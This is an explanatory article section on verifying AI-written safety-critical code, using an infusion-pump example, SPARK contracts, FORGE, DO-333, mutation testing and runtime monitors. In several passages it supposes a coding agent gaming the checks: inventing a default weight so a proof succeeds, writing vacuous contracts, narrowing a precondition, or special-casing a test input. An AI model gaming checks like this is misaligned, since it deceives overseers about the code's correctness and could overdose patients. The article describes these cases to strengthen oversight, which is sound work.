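Wang is right that raw fault rates can't go straight into the formula for commercial devices. But he concedes that software written in the clinic is a separate problem, and the formula suggests that it could be a serious one. Suppose a script has a 5% chance of a hazardous defect, ten times that of a device module, because nobody but its author has checked it. The clinic uses it only 10,000 times. With so little testing, the defect might be one that appears once in 1,000 uses, or 10 times in all, and at the same 20% rate it would injure two people. The average harm per script is then

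0.05 × 2 = 0.1 people

which is exactly the average for a device module (0.005 × 20), although the clinic uses the script a thousandth as often.

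## What evidence could justify relying on AI-written code?

Better checks by manufacturers would reduce harm from AI-written code even if coding models never improved, because fewer hazardous defects would get through. Review is less useful when nobody understands the code, and no company can run enough tests to demonstrate the low failure rates expected in aviation. Some other kinds of evidence, such as formal proof, depend much less on who wrote the code. In formal proof, a program called a prover uses logic to check that the code meets a precisely stated requirement for every permitted input.

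### A contract for the infusion rate

The precise statement is called a *contract*. Its precondition must hold before a function runs, and its postcondition must hold when the function finishes. Here is a contract for the pump's rate calculation in SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language designed for proof. The numerical limits are illustrative.

```
function Infusion_Rate
  (Dose, Weight : Float; Unit : Weight_Unit; Concentration : Float)
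   return Float
with
  Pre  => Dose in 0.01 .. 1.0
          and then To_Kg (Weight, Unit) in 0.5 .. 250.0
          and then Concentration in 20.0 .. 400.0,
  Post => abs (Infusion_Rate'Result
               - Dose * To_Kg (Weight, Unit) * 60.0 / Concentration)
          <= 0.01;
```

The dose is in micrograms per kilogram per minute, the concentration in micrograms per millilitre and the result in millilitres per hour. `To_Kg` leaves weights in kilograms unchanged and multiplies weights in pounds by 0.45359237. The postcondition requires the result to be within 0.01 mL/h of the correct rate.

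According to IEEE SecDev's *SPARK Tutorial Slides* (2019), the prover tries to show that the code runs without errors such as reading past the end of a list, and that a function's postcondition holds whenever its precondition held at the time of the call. It also checks that every call satisfies the precondition.

Suppose a coding agent writes a function that ignores the unit of weight. For a weight of 154 pounds, it returns 11.55 mL/h, but the contract requires 5.24 mL/h, so the proof fails. This exposes the error even if nobody thought to test a weight in pounds, but only because someone included the unit in the contract.

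A missing weight is trickier. If the program reads an empty field as zero, the call breaks the precondition and the prover reports it. But the agent could make the proof succeed by filling in 70 kg before the call, and a small child would then get an overdose from a function with a complete proof. To prevent this, the engineers would need a second contract requiring the code that reads the record to give no rate when the weight is missing.

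The prover can't check whether 0.1 micrograms is the right dose for this patient, whether the pump should allow doses as high as 1.0, or whether a hospital has stored pounds in a field labelled kilograms. The proof's guarantee also depends on the compiler, the processor and the pump's motor working correctly.

### Proofs that prove too little

An agent that writes both the code and its contract can write a contract that rules out almost nothing. For example, the postcondition "the rate is not negative" allows a rate of 11.55 mL/h, but also a pump that never delivers anything.

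Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often AI-written proofs are this weak. They had Claude Opus 4.7 solve programming exercises by an existing method that uses Dafny, a language with its own prover. On one benchmark, the prover accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separate specification. The prompt probably explains much of this result, because its worked example had no postcondition either. The 1.9% figure also slightly understates how many programs had meaningful postconditions, since some postconditions make sense without referring to anything else.

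Requiring a link to a specification helps, but the specification can still be wrong. In Vempaty and colleagues' system, which enforces this link, 11% of fully proved programs on one benchmark and 15% on another failed hidden tests. Some of these failures may have come from the translation into another language or from the tests.

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe two ways a valid proof can mislead. One is that the prover may be checking a description that doesn't match the real code. Researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how Etcd, a data store, implements a well-known algorithm. Claude essentially reproduced the description in the algorithm's original paper. Claude's version passed every check but had little to do with Etcd.

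Second, the specification may not match what people wanted. Researchers gave an AI tool a false arithmetic statement that began with 3^x = 5. The tool added the assumption that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies the equation, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false conclusion became provable. An agent could do something similar with the pump by adding `Unit = Kilograms` to the precondition. The function without a conversion would then pass. The prover would still reject calls that use pounds, but only if the proof also covers the code making those calls.

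Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in stressing how much expertise it takes. Their examples still give good reason to have a person approve the contract and to stop the agent from editing it afterwards.

### The cost of proof is falling

Formal proof used to be too expensive for most software. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, has only about 8,700 lines of C, but proving it correct took experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. The work ran to 180 million lines according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), and to a billion according to Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*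 (2026).

The following month, AI Founders' *DeepMind's Agents Wrote 6.5 Million Lines of Proof for Signal* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind's agents had proved key security properties of Signal, a messaging app, in four weeks. People wrote 26,000 lines, or one for every 250 lines of proof. A machine checks the proof, so nobody has to read it. People still have to decide what is worth proving, and AI doesn't yet help much with that.

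Security is also a favourable case because experts can state a rule such as "never read past the end of a list" once and reuse it for almost any program. A pump maker has to state the dosing rules for its own pump, and it must learn that some hospitals record weight in pounds before it can account for this in a contract.

### FORGE

Wei and colleagues built a system called FORGE for developers who don't want to read or write formal mathematics. It has seven phases:

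1. Engineers write a numbered list of requirements.
2. Claude writes a Java program in five stages, starting with the overall structure, and records which requirement each part implements. The developer reviews each stage. Automatic checks make sure that the program compiles, covers every requirement and uses only simple forms of Java that the later phases can handle.
3. A conventional program converts the Java into a structured model.
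4. Another converts that model into a state machine, which lists the program's modes and the events that move it between them.
5. FORGE generates three formal descriptions from these models.
6. Three tools check the descriptions. Dafny checks each change of mode against a contract. FDR4 looks for modes where the program gets stuck or loops forever. Isabelle proves that every mode has a next step and that certain conditions always hold. A further audit rejects proofs of statements that are trivially true.
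7. FORGE turns each failure into an instruction that points to the relevant Java code. Claude makes the correction, and the checks run again.

The researchers tried FORGE on three published robot designs. They also had Claude write each program in a single attempt, with no feedback from the provers.

| System | Lines of Java | Requirements | Verified with feedback | Single attempts that compiled | Single attempts verified |
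|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground robot that avoids obstacles | 221 | 23 | 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Safety controller for an underwater vehicle | 613 | 51 | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Robot that searches for a chemical leak | 618 | 81 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

With the provers' feedback, every run succeeded within three rounds. In a separate experiment, Claude received errors from the compiler and the conversion steps but not from the provers, and all 15 programs failed at least one prover. Success therefore depended on the provers' feedback, not just on the chance to try again.

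The result of 0 out of 30 overstates the danger of Claude's first attempts. Every attempt at the ground robot used a name that conflicted with a reserved word in the formal tools, an error that would not have caused the robot to collide with anything. The attempts at the chemical detector never reached the provers.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge FORGE's limits. They tested only Claude, Java and one kind of controller. They haven't proved that the conversions preserve the program's meaning, and nobody has qualified the chain of tools for aviation. They describe the output as evidence for a human engineer to review.

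Another weakness is that FORGE generates its contracts from the Java program, so a mistake in the program may appear in the contract too. FORGE should catch an alarm mode that a pump can never leave. It would probably miss a rate calculation that ignores pounds, because its coverage check finds missing requirements but not badly implemented ones.

### GNAT Foundry

AdaCore, which sells tools for Ada and SPARK, now offers GNAT Foundry, a commercial product that combines AI and proof. In *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software*, a blog post from November 2026, AdaCore claims that the product pairs AI-written code with SPARK proof and full traceability to requirements, and "proves every line". Cramer and McIntyre (2025) explored a similar combination in *Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK*.

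The value of that claim depends on what the tool proves about each line. AdaCore uses "Silver" for a proof that code has no run-time errors and "Gold" for a proof that it has properties it should have. A rate calculation that ignores pounds could reach Silver, because 11.55 is a valid number. To catch the overdose, the manufacturer needs a Gold proof with a contract that covers units.

AdaCore's own trials suggest that Gold is harder for AI than Silver. In one, an agent working on navigation software for a simulated rover reached Silver by itself and wrote the Gold contracts, but had mixed results in proving them. An agent did better on standard cryptography. AdaCore's *Content by M. Anthony Aiello* describes how AI wrote and proved such code without human guidance, starting from the US National Security Agency's formal specifications. Those exact specifications probably helped a lot, and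 a pump maker would usually have to write its own.

### Credit for proof under DO-333

Aviation has had rules for formal proof since December 2011, when RTCA published DO-333, the *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A*. According to NASA's *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, a company that follows DO-333 can use proof to meet DO-178C objectives without justifying it as an alternative method. Cofer and Miller's *DO 333 case studies* shows what the evidence could look like for a flight guidance system, but doesn't attempt a complete certification.

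AdaCore's *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance* explains how a company could use SPARK in this way. The contracts serve as the low-level requirements, the prover checks the code against them, and the company uses the proof to justify doing less testing. For the ground spoilers, the contract would be the low-level requirement for `deploy`, written in SPARK. A proof covers all eight combinations of the three conditions, so it would expose the missing brackets that a valid set of four tests missed. But it would not reveal that the requirement omitted the thrust levers.

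Engineers still have to show that the contract captures the original requirement and test the program on the aircraft's computer. If the prover replaces other checks, it needs qualification as a verification tool. The language model that wrote the proof does not need to be qualified as long as a qualified prover checks the proof, which avoids most of the difficulty of qualifying a language model.

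Avionics developers were using formal methods before the DO-333 supplement existed, since at least the 1990s, according to Military Embedded Systems. DO-333 covers three kinds: deductive proof, which SPARK uses; model checking, which explores the states a design can reach; and abstract interpretation, which works out the range of values a program can produce.

IEC 62304 has no equivalent supplement. It lets manufacturers choose their verification methods, so a pump maker could offer a proof as part of its unit verification but would still have to test the whole system.

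### Keeping the model away from the tests

Some other methods divide up the work that a language model does. For example, a company could have AI draft a diagram and use a qualified generator to turn it into code, an approach that earns certification credit under DO-178C. In the pump example, the generator would prevent slips such as a misplaced bracket, but if the diagram had no step for converting pounds, the code would have none either.

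Tests are also more useful if the model that wrote the code did not help write them. A tester who works only from the requirement "convert pounds to kilograms" will expect 5.24 mL/h and catch a function that returns 11.55. If the requirement never mentions pounds, she will probably miss the fault. At levels A and B, DO-178C requires someone other than the code's author to write these tests, while IEC 62304 lets the manufacturer decide who writes them.

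The separation has to continue while the agent corrects its code. When code fails a unit test, Kirchner and Knoll withhold the details from the model so that it can't tailor the code to that test. An agent told that 154 pounds should give 5.24 could add a special case for 154 and leave every other weight wrong. FORGE gives the agent details of each failed proof, which is less risky because no special case can satisfy a contract that covers every weight.

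### Planting faults on purpose

A manufacturer that lets a model write tests needs to know whether those tests would detect a fault. *Mutation testing* measures this. A tool makes small deliberate changes to the code, one at a time, and runs the tests after each. If a test fails, it has detected the planted fault.

Suppose the pump's rate calculation is correct and has three tests, all with the usual dose and concentration:

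- **Test A:** 70 kg should give 5.25 mL/h.
- **Test B:** 154 pounds should give 5.24 mL/h.
- **Test C:** 250 kg, the maximum weight, should give 18.75 mL/h.

| Planted fault | A alone | A and B | A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 6 instead of 60 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Skip the conversion from pounds | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Convert pounds with 0.54 instead of 0.4536 | Missed | Caught | Caught |
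| Reject a weight of exactly 250 kg | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| **Share caught** | **25%** | **75%** | **100%** |

Mutation testing could also reveal the line that fills in 70 kg for a missing weight. The tool might change 70 to 80, and every test would still pass because none covers a missing weight. An engineer who investigated why the tests missed the change would find that nobody had requested the line.

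But a high score doesn't mean that the tests are right. If the code and the tests share a wrong assumption about units, the tests may catch every fault the tool plants while the pump gives the wrong dose. And if nobody knew that the pump needed a unit conversion, the code would have no conversion for the tool to break.

Neither IEC 62304 nor DO-178C requires mutation testing, but it would help a device maker show that its test procedures are adequate, as IEC 62304 requires. For aircraft, it would supplement coverage measurements, not replace them.

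### Checks that run inside the pump

Some faults will remain after all of this, so engineers can also limit what the code can do. The simplest way is to check inputs before the code uses them. A pump that rejects weights over 250 kg would catch an entry of 700 from someone who left out the decimal point in 70.0. It would accept 154, the same weight in pounds, because 154 kg is also a possible weight.

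A *runtime monitor* checks the program while it runs. This pump's monitor could ask the nurse to key in the patient's weight, compare it with the weight used in the calculation, and keep the pump from starting if the two differ by more than 10%. That would catch both the confusion between 70 and 154 and the invented 70 kg for a 20 kg child. It would miss an error of 8%, and it would also miss the wrong weight if the nurse copied 154 from the record. A monitor that only recalculated the rate from the same wrong weight would not catch the mistake.

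Engineers also have to decide what happens when a monitor finds a problem. Refusing to start an infusion is usually safe, but stopping one that maintains a patient's blood pressure could kill the patient. It may be better for the pump to sound an alarm and continue at the last rate a nurse confirmed.

Manufacturers that have already written SPARK contracts for their code can reuse some of that work. Embedded Computing Design's *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* explains that the contracts can also run as checks during testing, which gives engineers some protection against a fault in the prover or compiler.

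Monitors suit AI-written code because they can be short even when the code they check is long. An agent might write thousands of lines for the pump, while an engineer writes the 20 lines that check whether a dose is plausible and proves them correct. Under IEC 62304, such a monitor can be used to control risk. In aviation, monitoring software must meet the assurance level for the worst failure it guards against, so a monitor for the spoilers would have to meet level A.

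### Can AI write the safety argument?

Language models can also draft the argument that all this evidence shows the software is safe. The FAA's AI roadmap suggested that AI could generate certification documents. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, written for NASA, Graydon and Lehman (2025) looked for scientific support for such ideas.

A literature search found 14 relevant works on using AI models to write or review safety arguments, eight of which tested how well this worked. Some tested models' knowledge of the notation that engineers use, which is explained in online manuals. Others checked whether a model could reproduce what people had written. In one, a model looked for weaknesses in 58 statements from a safety argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and completely identified more than half of those that people had listed. But the models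 might have seen the published examples in training, and these examples were tiny compared with the safety case for a real aircraft.

Graydon and Lehman concluded that nobody had shown the AI tools to be effective and that they were still "experimental". They argued that the hard part of a safety argument is working out the reasoning, so automating the writing may save little effort. It could even make things worse if engineers skim a fluent draft instead of working out the argument themselves. They also wanted researchers to compare AI with simpler aids, such as a checklist of common weaknesses.

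Models have improved greatly since that survey, so its results are poor evidence of what current models can do. The doubts about how to measure success still apply. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (2025) repeats NASA's criticism of a study that asked a model the same question five times and averaged the answers.

Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, points out that human work is often poor too. He suggests that engineers must justify using AI for now but may one day have to justify not using it. Parasoft, which sells testing tools, thinks models can draft safety evidence if engineers restrict them to verifiable sources. For the pump, that restriction would prevent a model from inventing a test report, but the model could still cite a genuine report on weights typed in kilograms as evidence that the pump handles every weight.

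AI seems more promising for criticizing safety arguments than for writing them. If an engineer asks what could undermine the claim that the pump delivers the prescribed dose, a model might well mention that some hospitals record patients' weights in pounds. Proofs and tests can't reveal that problem if the requirements don't account for it. The engineer can check the suggestion by calling a few hospitals. But if the model finds nothing wrong, that is only weak evidence that the argument is sound, because the model might have accepted a false assumption, such as that a nurse would always notice an overdose.

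Neither DO-178C nor IEC 62304 gives special credit for using an AI critic. If an aircraft maker wants an AI critic to replace a required review, the usual tool qualification rules apply.

### Which evidence suits which software?

No method covers the weaknesses of all the others, and few projects have the resources to use every one. The table gives a rough judgment of where each is worth the effort and lists the main requirements.

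| Method | Class C device code | Class A device code | Level A aircraft code | Hospital script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and proof | Worth it for short calculations that can injure a patient | Rarely worth it | Worth it, with credit under DO-333 | Seldom practical |
| AI-drafted diagram and qualified generator | Possible, but with no special credit | Rarely worth it | Good option, with credit for many code checks | Not practical |
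| Tests independent of the model | Essential in practice, though the standard doesn't clearly require them | Worth it for the required system tests | Required | A few cases that someone works out by hand |
| Mutation testing | Worth it, especially if a model wrote the tests | Optional | Useful addition to coverage | Optional |
| Input checks and monitors | Worth it; must be outside the software system to lower its class | Simple range checks | Worth it, with the monitor also at level A | Best value: reject impossible inputs and count records before and after |
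| AI critic of the safety argument | Useful alongside human review | Useful for questioning whether class A is right | Useful alongside the required reviews | Useful before first use, with a clinician judging the answers |
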